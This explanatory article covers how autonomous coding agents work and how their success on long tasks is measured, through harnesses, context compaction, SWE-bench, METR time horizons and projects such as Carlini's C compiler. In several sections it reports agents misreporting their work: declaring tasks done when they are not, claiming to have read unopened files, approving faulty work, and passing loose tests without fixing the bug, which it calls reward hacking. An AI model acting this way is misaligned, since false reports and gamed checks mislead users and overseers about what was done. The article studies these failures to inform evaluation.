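# Autonomous Coding Agents: What They Complete and How Their Performance on Long Tasks Is Measured

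## What a coding agent is and what it means to finish a task

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code, working in a loop until it stops or its budget runs out. A person gives it a goal in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. The agent then looks through the project's files, changes some of them, runs the program, reads the errors and tries again, without needing a person to approve each step. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Simon Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* defines agents as software that will "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He thinks coding agents are useful because they can execute code, since a model that cannot run its code cannot check whether it works.

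Language models came into everyday programming as code completion. From 2021, GitHub's Copilot suggested the next line or block as a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or ignored it. A chatbot can return a whole program in answer to a question, but the person still has to copy the code into the project, run it and paste any error message back into the chat. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference between completion assistants and agents to tools. A completion assistant works from material the code editor has selected beforehand, whereas an agent searches the project for what it needs and can compile and test its own attempts. They write that agents went from academic prototypes to an established class of product in 2024 and 2025.

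Product names don't reliably indicate which kind of system someone is using. According to *Agentic Education* (2026), Copilot has since gained a mode in which it edits several files and runs commands by itself, and so has the code editor Cursor. Autonomy also depends on settings. Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user turns that off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%.

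### Model, harness and context window

The model only takes in and produces text, in units called tokens (words or pieces of words), so it cannot open a file itself. The software around it, called the harness and sometimes the scaffold, supplies a list of tools, which are operations such as "search the files", "edit this line" or "run this command". When the model's output requests a tool in the agreed format, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka compares the model to an engine and the agent to a control loop around it.

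At every call, the harness sends the model the history of the job so far: the instructions, the model's earlier reasoning, its tool requests and their results. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a session in which an agent repairs a failing test, and the text grows with each step. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so on a long job the harness has to keep some of the history and shorten or drop the rest.

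Two products built on the same model can therefore behave differently, and a product can change from week to week even when its model doesn't. The five open-source harnesses that Ben Sghaier and colleagues followed averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. A performance figure for a coding agent therefore applies to a specific model and harness on a specific date.

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task. Models do not produce identical output every time, so two runs of the same task from the same starting point may end differently.

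### From a bug report to a submitted change

In an invented example, a group of volunteers maintains a small program that divides shared expenses. The program's files and the record of every past change to them form a repository. A user writes, "Three of us split a bill of 10.00, and the program set each share at 3.33. That adds up to 9.99, but the shares should add up to the bill."

The repository already contains unit tests, short programs that run one piece of the code on a known input and compare the result with the correct answer. One checks that a bill of 12.00 split among four people gives 3.00 each. If a later change made that test fail, programmers would call it a regression, meaning that something that used to work has stopped working.

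A volunteer hands the complaint to a coding agent. The agent searches the files for the word "split" and finds a function that divides the bill and rounds each share to the nearest cent. It runs the function on 10.00 and three people and gets the same total of 9.99. It then adds a rule that the first person pays one cent more if the rounded shares fall short of the bill. It writes a new test for the user's example, which now gives 3.34, 3.33 and 3.33, and runs it along with the old tests. They all pass. The agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into the project's main copy, and ends with the message "Fixed. The shares now always add up to the total." A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the main copy, will read the proposal and either merge it or ask for changes.

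### Four meanings of "finished"

**The agent reports that the task is finished.** In the invented case, the closing message is wrong. Splitting a bill of 20.00 among three people gives rounded shares of 6.67, which add up to 20.01, and the new rule corrects only shortfalls. The agent wrote "always" on the basis of one example.

Coding agents sometimes report that a task is finished when it isn't. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a session in which a developer asked for an item-by-item check that a feature was complete and working. The agent reported that all 10 tasks were in place, and the developer replied with a database error about a missing column. A report can also be false when most of the work is sound. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that merged the right changes, passed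 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to a different place from the one the pull request tracked, so the task was still unfinished. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of a sample of 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents.

The accuracy of an agent's report is separate from the quality of its work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as overclaiming if it reports having read a file that it never opened, even if the delivered work is correct. An agent that stops halfway and says so has not overclaimed.

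**Its self-tests pass.** A self-test is a test or check that the agent writes or chooses and runs on its own work. It is better evidence than a closing message because the program ran and gave the expected answer. But the agent chose what to test. If it overlooked bills that round upwards when it wrote the rule, it could overlook them again for the same reason when it wrote the test. The result is a false pass, a check that reports success on work that does not meet the request.

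**Hidden tests pass.** Someone else can write tests that the agent cannot see and use them to score its work. SWE-bench, a widely used set of tasks from real open-source projects, works this way. According to Epoch AI, the agent receives the code as it stood before the repair and the text of the complaint, and its patch (the set of edits it submits) must pass two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests cover the new behaviour and must change from failing to passing. For the expenses program, these might check that the shares add up to the total when 10.00 or 20.00 is split among three people. Pass-to-pass tests cover existing behaviour and must keep passing, like the test that splits 12.00 among four. The agent's patch fails on 20.00, but if in a second run the agent adjusts the first person's share by the whole difference, up or down, the new patch passes every test.

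Hidden tests can still be wrong, either rejecting correct patches or accepting incorrect ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from a pull request can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and not every correct solution. A test that required the first person to pay the extra cent would reject an equally good patch that charged it to the last person.

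Tests can also be too loose. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) examines an attempt to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The bug was that a command to "flush" output (send it on at once) had no effect. The model Qwen3-Coder-30B left that command broken and instead made every ordinary write flush. The patch passed the project's official test because the test writes some text, gives the flush command, writes again, and then checks only whether a flush took place at some point.

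**A maintainer accepts the change.** The second patch for the expenses program gets every sum right, but when a club of 300 splits a bill of 100.00, it charges the first member 1.33 and everyone else 0.33. A maintainer would probably send it back, and might point out that the project already has a function for spreading leftover cents.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written pull requests without telling them who or what had written each one. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the hidden tests. Some objected to style, and others found that a patch broke other code or failed to solve the problem. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and all ran in one harness, and newer models may do better.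 The models also had only one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. METR does not treat the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do.

Maintainers' judgments are also imperfect. When METR slipped in human-written changes that these same projects had merged years before, the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. The "roughly half" figure already adjusts for this. The four meanings of finishing a task are not cumulative either, so a patch can meet a higher one without meeting all those below it. For example, a maintainer can accept a sound patch that fails an overly strict hidden test, although in METR's small check of rejected patches this happened on only 1 issue out of 27.

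A verifier is any procedure that judges finished work, such as a test suite, a reference program, a second model or a proof checker. Published success rates depend heavily on which verifier is used. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Among sessions that produced code for people in software jobs, a model that read the transcripts judged 89% at least partially successful. The share falls to 34% under a stricter definition, which requires full success and concrete evidence of it, such as passing tests, recorded changes that match the work, or the user's confirmation.

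### Running time, human working time and success rate

Suppose the agent spent four minutes on the expenses program, a skilled programmer new to the project would have needed forty minutes, and seven out of ten runs produced a patch that passed the hidden tests. People often confuse these three quantities, partly because two of them are lengths of time.

Running time is how long the agent works. In Claude Code, Anthropic measured the time from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. In early 2026, the median was about 45 seconds, and the longest one in a thousand lasted around 42 minutes. Running time can also accumulate across agents working in parallel. OpenAI (2026) put its research staff's use in mid-August at 3.1 "agent-workdays" per human workday, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. This ratio measures how much the agents ran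 and does not show that they did the work of three people for each one employed.

Human working time is how long a skilled person would need to do a task, and it is used to gauge the task's difficulty. Anthropic compared its 42-minute figure with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks of nearly five hours, and explained that the five hours were how long a person would take, not the model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for a new hire or freelance contractor, and someone who already knew the code would often need less time.

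Success rate is the share of runs that end in success, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which of the four meanings of "finished" applies. The same rate can also result from very different patterns. An agent with a rate of 70% over ten tasks may complete seven of them every time and three never, or may complete each of them seven times in ten. Someone choosing what to delegate would much prefer the first agent because its failures are predictable. The other two quantities, how long the agent runs and how long the task takes a person, don't determine whether the agent succeeds, since it can run for six hours and fail at something a person does in ten minutes.

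METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a fitted curve gives an agent a 50% chance of success. METR puts the horizon of GPT-5, which it added in August 2025, at around 2 hours 17 minutes. By May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

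The claim that an agent "completed" many hours of work raises several questions. How does an agent get from a request to a finished change, and how does it stay focused on the goal when a project lasts for days? Who wrote the tests that decided the score, and do they measure the right thing? How are passes and failures converted into a length of human work, and how reliable is the result? Why do success rates fall when tasks are longer, or when the same agent has to succeed every time? Why do agents approve their own faulty code, and which outside checks catch it? How much of the work that agents complete in tests do they also complete for the people who use them?

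## How an agent works through one task

The program that turns a language model into a coding agent can be very short. In outline, many harnesses run a loop like this one:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + request
repeat until the step limit:
    if context is almost full:
        context = shorten(context)
    reply = model(context)
    add reply to context
    if reply requests no tool:
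        stop and hand over the changed files
    for each tool request in reply:
        result = run the tool
        add result to context
```

The model, not the loop, determines the order of work through the tools it requests, and it can skip a step or go back to an earlier one. The steps below are the usual ones for a bug report, with the expenses program as the example.

### From the request to the final message

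The first call to the model contains the harness's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured the instructions and tool descriptions at about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool runs shell commands. The model normally responds with a short interpretation of the task and a first tool call. This step fails when the agent misreads the user's request or when the request leaves something out. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe a task whose instructions told the agent to use a folder's name as a fallback. Two agents did so and returned "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample".

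To find the code responsible, the agent requests a search for "split" and gets back the matching lines. It then opens the most likely files to identify the function to change, and their text also enters the context window. An agent can choose the wrong function, or read so much that the window fills before it has changed anything. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), which compares the source code of 13 harnesses, cites earlier studies of agents' logs. Those studies found that locating the bug was the main bottleneck and that agents spent more of their activity navigating the repository than writing patches.

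Some harnesses then have the model write a plan, a list of remaining steps that it updates as it goes. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested planning on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks from SWE-bench. The harness stored the plan separately and added the current version to every call to the model. Without a plan, the weakest of the four models, Nemotron-3 30B, ended 69% of its runs before editing any file. Planning reduced that to 28% and raised the model's success rate from 13.6% to 25.2%. For the two strongest models, planning cut costs by about 30% and lowered success by two points or less, mainly because the agents did less repeated checking after their edits. Planning does not help if the agent has misjudged the cause of the fault.

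To reproduce the fault, the agent runs the program in a way that shows it. It splits 10.00 among three people and gets a total of 9.99, which is added to its context window. The agent can repeat this check after its edit, although it may have reproduced a different fault from the user's, or only one case of it. One study that Rombaut cites found that agents that wrote tests early succeeded more often. In another, prompts that added or removed testing changed the success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points, so early testing may often be a sign that a run is going well rather than the cause.

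To edit a file, the model typically outputs the file's name, the exact text to replace and the new text. The harness returns a confirmation or an error. The edit fails if the old text does not match the file character for character. Fan and colleagues' harness also refuses to edit a file that the agent has not read, and it checks each changed Python file for errors such as undefined names. These checks would not catch the faulty rule from the earlier example, which corrected shortfalls but not excesses, because that rule is valid code.

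The agent then runs its example and the project's tests, and the output, which can be one line or a log of many thousands of characters, is added to its context. Fan and colleagues' harness cuts each result to 24,000 characters, so an agent can miss an error message in the part that was cut. An agent can also read the output correctly and then request an action that doesn't follow from its own reasoning. Rombaut cites a study that found such mismatches in only 0.5% to 4.8% of steps, but they were strongly associated with failure.

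When a test fails, the agent uses the error message to make its next edit, then runs the code again. Agents often fail at this stage by repeating themselves. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, traces a run on a Django bug in which the model repeated a request from seven turns earlier without having edited any source file. The harness, which compares commands by fixed rules, inserted a reminder to change approach. In Fan and colleagues' harness, five identical calls in a row trigger a reminder, and eight identical failing calls end the run.

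The run stops when the model replies without requesting a tool or when the run reaches a limit, which was 300 steps in that harness. The output is the changed files and a closing message. An agent can stop too early, perhaps because its own test was too easy, or keep checking a patch that is already correct.

### ReAct, SWE-agent and Agentless

The loop comes from ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model writes its reasoning, requests an action and receives the result before it reasons again. In the example, this lets the model take the 9.99 into account, which it could not do if it had to write the whole solution at the start.

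ReAct was a general method, not one designed for software projects. In 2024 John Yang and colleagues released SWE-agent, which let a model search, view and edit files using commands designed for models instead of people. They called this set of commands an agent-computer interface and argued that its design affects how well the agent performs. For instance, models replaced an exact string more reliably than they edited by line number.

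Agentless, also from 2024, replaced the free loop with a fixed series of scripts. Xia and colleagues argued that many tasks did not need an agent. The scripts prompt the model to identify the relevant files, then the relevant classes and functions, then the relevant lines. The model then generates 20 patches by default, each independently, and the scripts choose one by majority vote. At the time, this matched or beat agents on SWE-bench. However, later stages cannot send the work back to earlier ones, so if the model picks the wrong file at the start, all 20 patches are likely to be in the wrong place.

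Current harnesses have mostly kept the free loop. It is the main control structure in seven of Rombaut's 13, including Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. Claude Code is not among the 13 because Anthropic has not published its source code. Five of the 13 also still use exact string replacement. Fewer features of Agentless remain, but several harnesses still generate more than one patch and have a model choose between them. The order in which Agentless works also resembles the instructions in current harnesses. The instructions in Fan and colleagues' harness, for example, are to explore first, read a file before changing it and run focused tests afterwards.

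Some models still need special commands, and others don't. SWE-agent's developers later released mini-SWE-agent, which has no special commands. When Fan and colleagues removed the file and search tools and left only the shell, the largest model, Nemotron-3 550B, improved from 65.8% to 69.4% on SWE-bench Verified at less than half the cost, and it combined several operations in one command. Nemotron-3 30B fell from 25.2% to 10.2%. On a second benchmark, 66% of the 30B model's shell-only runs ended after it tried to use the removed tools, a habit it had acquired in training.

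### How training teaches the loop

Developers can teach a model this way of working through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to scores for its own attempts. For coding, the score usually comes from tests. *SWE-Hub* (2026), from Baidu's Qianfan Team, describes how to produce coding tasks that can be scored this way in bulk. Its system packages a repository with everything needed to run it, plus a test command and a program that reads the results. It then inserts a bug and keeps the task only if tests that used to pass now fail. The tests can then score any attempted repair without human review.

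In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times and the training program compares each score with the average:

adjustment for a run = its score − average score of all runs on that task

If one run in four passes, the average score is 0.25, so the passing run gets +0.75 and each failing run gets −0.25. The program then changes the model to make the replies in the passing run more likely and those in the failing runs less likely. If runs that reproduce a fault before fixing it pass more often, the model learns to do this more often without being told to. The method is crude because the score covers the whole run, so it rewards useless steps in a passing run along with the useful ones. If all four runs pass or all four fail, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing.

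A simpler method uses the same kind of test scores to choose examples for a model to imitate. In *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), a large model, Qwen3.8-Max, made five attempts at each of about 10,000 tasks that required rebuilding a whole project from a description. The researchers discarded the low-scoring runs and trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 10,947 of the remaining runs. The smaller model's score rose from 23.8% to 46.4% on NL2Repo-Bench, which sets the same kind of task, and from 65.8% to 72.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Because it was learning from a stronger model, these gains do not show how much selecting runs by test score contributed.

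Both methods favour work that a program can check. Projects without good tests rarely get into the training set. *From Repositories to Training Environments* excludes projects that need outside services, a graphical interface or special hardware. *DeNovoSWE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps only repositories where at least 90% of the existing tests pass and the tests exercise more than half of the code. In the remaining projects, qualities that no test measures do not affect the score. The patch that put all the leftover cents on one club member would score as well as one that spread them evenly. An agent would also get full marks for passing the tests without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking.

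### When the context window fills

mini-SWE-agent removes nothing from its history, so a run ends when it outgrows the context window. The simplest remedy is to shorten old tool results. Lewis's harness starts doing this when the text reaches half the window. It keeps the four newest results whole and only the beginning and end of older ones, cutting them further as they age. In the Django run, it cut one result from 26,684 characters to 512.

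The more common remedy is compaction, in which a model summarises the earlier conversation and the agent continues from the summary. According to *Slipstream* (2026), harnesses now do this routinely and well before the window is full, partly because models perform worse as the text gets longer. Fan and colleagues used both remedies in their harness. It replaced bulky old results with short markers when the usable window was 60% full, and summarised the oldest remaining material at 85%. It kept the original request and the latest turns word for word.

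A summary has to leave things out before anyone knows what the agent will need. In the formal version in *KVMem* (2026), there are two different histories *H*₁ and *H*₂ for which the summarising step *C* gives the same result, *C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂). An agent that has only the summary cannot answer a question whose answer differs between them. Suppose the agent working on the expenses program read early on that the project already had a function for spreading leftover cents. If the summary omits this, the agent may write a second one. It could find the original by searching, but only if it had a reason to look. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports that when most of a summary is right, the model acts as if the summary were complete and does not reread the files.

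The user's instructions are harder to recover because they may not be in any file. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes agents losing preferences that the user had stated earlier. Repeated summarizing makes the problem worse. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI all build each new summary on the last one, so a lost detail does not return by itself. Of the 13 harnesses Rombaut studied, only Gemini CLI checks its summaries, using an extra model call to find out whether anything critical is missing.

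Saving notes to files partly gets around this. Gemini CLI and another harness, Cline, let the model write lasting instructions to files, which the harness loads in later sessions. But as with summaries, the agent must guess what will matter. Storing everything avoids the guess, but then the agent has to look things up. Fan and colleagues kept the full text of every shortened result and gave the models a tool for retrieving it. In more than half of the 64 set-ups with this tool, the models never used it, and success was no higher than when the text could not be retrieved.

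On single bug reports, running out of context is a bigger problem than losing information when the harness manages it. With a window of 32,000 tokens, the four models Fan and colleagues tested solved on average 36 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified when the harness managed the context than when it did not. With 128,000 tokens, the gain was under 3 points because few runs exceeded the window. Each task is a single request with no later user comments, so these results barely test whether agents forget a user's preferences.

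### How much the harness changes the score

Lewis compared two settings of one harness using the same model. The basic setting sent the full history and stopped when it no longer fit in the context window. The other shortened old results, interrupted repetition and corrected some predictable command errors. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a very small window of 20,480 tokens, the basic setting solved 43 of 169 tasks and the other solved 72. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the two settings gave similar results. The experiment does not show how much each of the three changes contributed, and Lewis had developed the settings partly on tasks from the same benchmarks.

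Products that people use differ less. In October 2026, Liu and Han reported running each of seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, which most earlier comparisons had not done. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified each of four models solved, with the results of repeat runs after commas.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
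|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

No harness was best for every model. Across all seven, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of these tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching the model changed 26%. Forty-five tasks are too few to detect small differences, so Liu and Han also ran four of the models on most of the remaining tasks. On those tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points.

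Some combinations of model and harness did score poorly. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The likely cause is a limit on reply length. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four of the OpenCode runs ended that way, and 33 of them failed. But OpenCode was the best of the three harnesses for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, so a harness's results with one model are a poor guide to its results with another.

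Cost varied more across harnesses than success did. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), an earlier comparison of three harnesses on 50 tasks, found differences of at most 8 points in success but a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task. In Liu and Han's runs, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success. For Claude Opus 5.5, the harnesses' costs were within 10% of each other. A harness with short initial instructions can still use many tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent sent the least text at the start but used the most tokens of the three, because it took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and each step sends the history again.

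## How agents are kept working on projects that last days

An agent can usually handle a bug report in one session, a continuous conversation between the model and its harness. A project that lasts days exceeds the context window many times over, and repeatedly summarizing the conversation can lose decisions that later work depends on. If the harness starts a new session instead, the model has no memory of the old one. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no knowledge of the previous shift.

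A summary of that post by another writer, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists three ways the agents failed. Some tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with the code half-written. Some saw that earlier sessions had made progress and declared the whole project finished. Others marked features as complete without testing them end to end. Anthropic later found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context window filled.

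### The parts of a long-running harness

Suppose the volunteers from the earlier example want a web version of their expenses program, with accounts, groups and several currencies. A harness for this job would keep the state of the project in files, outside the conversation, and start every session from those files:

```
repeat until all features pass or the budget ends:
    start a session with an empty context window
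    agent reads the instructions, progress file and recent history
    agent chooses one unfinished feature and works on it
    agent runs the tests
    agent saves the code and updates the progress file
```

The harness needs a specification that describes the finished product as a list of features. One entry might be "deleting a payment updates every member's balance", with a flag for whether the feature passes its test. An agent starting a new session can then check what remains instead of judging by how complete the project looks. When Anthropic had agents build a copy of its claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 entries, all marked as failing at the start, according to Maxim's *The Discipline Layer*. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, reports that Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON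 than a text document.

The progress file records where the last session stopped and which attempts failed. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) calls the failed attempts the most important part, because later sessions otherwise repeat them. Agents also use version control, usually a program called git, which keeps every saved version of the code, called a commit, with a message describing the change. An agent can read recent messages to learn what happened and return to an earlier version if a session ruins the code.

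Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* uses a loop of a few lines that starts a new session with the same instructions whenever one ends. The loop never stops by itself. In a variant called the Ralph loop, the harness prompts the agent to report whether it has finished, and sends it back to work until it outputs an agreed word such as "DONE" or reaches a limit on rounds. Anthropic recommends this because agents sometimes do part of a long task and then find an excuse to stop. But "DONE" is still the agent's own report, so a test suite is a better guide to what remains.

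### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Anthropic's 2025 harness used two roles. An initialiser ran once and turned a short request, such as building a copy of the chat program Slack, into a feature list, a progress file, a repository and a setup script. In each later session, a coding agent read the progress file and the git history, worked on one feature and left an update for the next session. With Sonnet 4.5, the harness cleared the context window between sessions because summarising the conversation did not stop the model from ending its work too early.

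The later design has three agents that communicate by writing files. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification of what the product should do. The specification leaves the technical details open, since a mistake in them would carry through to everything built on them. A generator then writes the code in "sprints" of one feature each. Before each sprint, it proposes what it will build and how to check it, and an evaluator reviews the proposal until the two agree on a "sprint contract". The generator builds the feature and checks its own work. The evaluator then clicks through the running program as a user would, grades it, and returns the sprint with a list of faults if any grade falls below a fixed minimum.

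Anthropic's engineer tried this three-agent setup with Claude Opus 4.5 on a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games, and gave the same request to a single agent. The planner expanded the request into 16 features, and the contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. The single agent's program looked right, but the characters in its games did not respond to input. The three-agent version produced a playable game, although the character overlapped with a platform and a wall was too high to jump. It also cost over 20 times as much. One run of each kind is not enough to tell how much of the improvement came from the evaluator, the longer plan or the extra spending.

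In a second project, Claude Opus 4.6 built a music production program in about four hours, at a cost of $124. The generator tested the program before handing it over, but the evaluator reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In the next round, it reported that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

The evaluator needed a lot of correction before it worked this well. In early runs it identified real faults, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. Even then, it missed bugs in parts of the program it had not explored thoroughly.

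Newer models made some of this structure unnecessary. Opus 4.5 rarely rushed to finish, so the engineer stopped clearing the context window and relied on summaries. With Opus 4.6, he removed the sprints and had the evaluator check the whole build instead of each feature. He kept the planner because without it the generator built a product with fewer features.

### Carlini's C compiler

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported on a much larger project in which he had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions for a processor. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler could build Linux 6.9 for three families of processor. It also compiled large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and passed 99% of the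 tests in most compiler test suites.

No agent was in charge. Each agent worked in its own copy of the repository and claimed a task by adding a file with the task's name, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, git accepted the first file and the second agent had to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the other agents' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its task file to release its claim.

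Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. The tests printed only a few lines and wrote the rest to a log, so that their output did not fill the context window. Because the agents would run tests for hours, he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could recognise a regression. The samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the files.

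This division of labour worked while there were many separate failing tests. Compiling Linux was a single task, so all 16 agents met the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler, which he used as a trusted reference. A new test program used GCC to compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the resulting system worked, the fault was not in the files compiled by the agents' compiler. If it failed, the program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, to narrow down which ones the agents' compiler had handled wrongly. Each agent could then work on a different bug. Some files worked separately but failed together, so the agents also had to search for faulty pairs.

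The finished compiler still depends on GCC in places. Starting Linux on an x86 processor requires some 16-bit code that fits within 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that step. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a runnable program, were still faulty, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. The code it generates is less efficient than what GCC produces with all of GCC's optimisations switched off, and some projects do not compile. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations but did not fully succeed, because new features and fixes kept breaking what already worked.

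Outside readers questioned how autonomous and how original the work was. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes one who pointed out that a person had redesigned the tests and found a way forward when all 16 agents were stuck. Others objected that the model's training data contained existing compilers. The agents had no internet access, but they could still have recalled compiler code from training. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how well agents would write kinds of programs with few public examples.

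### Cursor's web browser

Cursor, the code editor company, tried far more agents on a less clearly defined goal. The engineer Wilson Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) that hundreds of agents had spent close to a week building a web browser and written over a million lines of code.

Lin's first attempt at coordinating agents also used locks. All the agents recorded their tasks in one shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Agents held the lock too long or did not release it, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three would have. Carlini's agents had a separate file for each task, which may be why they did not have this problem. Lin's agents also avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, because none was responsible for the whole project.

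The final design in Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* gave agents different roles. Planners divided up the project and wrote tasks but no code. Each worker completed one task in its own copy of the repository and sent its planner a report that included any concerns or departures from the plan. Lin also let workers commit code that contained errors. When he had required every commit to be correct, a single typing mistake could halt the system because many agents tried to fix it at once. Allowing errors helped the system reach about 1,000 commits an hour. He accepted that someone would need to prepare a clean version before any release.

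Two days after Cursor's announcement, a blogger tried to compile the code and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) reported that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. The browser may still have run at some point, since Willison (2026) mentions in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that he tried it within days of the announcement. The forum commenter nindalf found that the project relied on existing libraries to read web pages and run JavaScript, although Cursor's chief executive had described its rendering engine as "from-scratch". Lin acknowledged that the agents had used libraries they could have replaced. He attributed this to his instructions and wrote that the instructions for a later run listed the libraries the agents must not use.

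Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) examined how easy the code would be to change. The firm, which sells the tool it used, scored the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm encounters. It estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a system that scored 4. The analysis covered the code's structure and did not test whether the browser displayed pages correctly.

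The amount of code was also a poor guide to what the agents had achieved. The blogger who had failed to compile Cursor's browser later built a smaller one in three days with a single Codex agent. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that this browser uses 20,000 lines of Rust and no outside Rust libraries to display web pages.

### The Bun port

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate it from Zig into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused Bun to crash. Sumner worked for Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig and passed Bun's entire test suite in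 11 days, for around $165,000.

The agents started with more to check their work against than Cursor's had. The old code already defined what the new code should do, and the tests were in TypeScript, so they could run against either version. The tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks on one version of Linux. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common Zig patterns into Rust, and the result became a written guide for the agents. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which Rust requires programmers to make explicit. Sumner then tried the process on 3 files before starting on all 1,448.

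At the busiest times, about 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others reviewed it for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they found that code that compiled and looked plausible would free the same memory twice.

After the first translation, compiler errors and failing tests served as the list of remaining work. The compiler initially reported about 16,000 errors, which the harness divided among the agents. The agents then worked through the failing tests. In the two days after the first run on Bun's central test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

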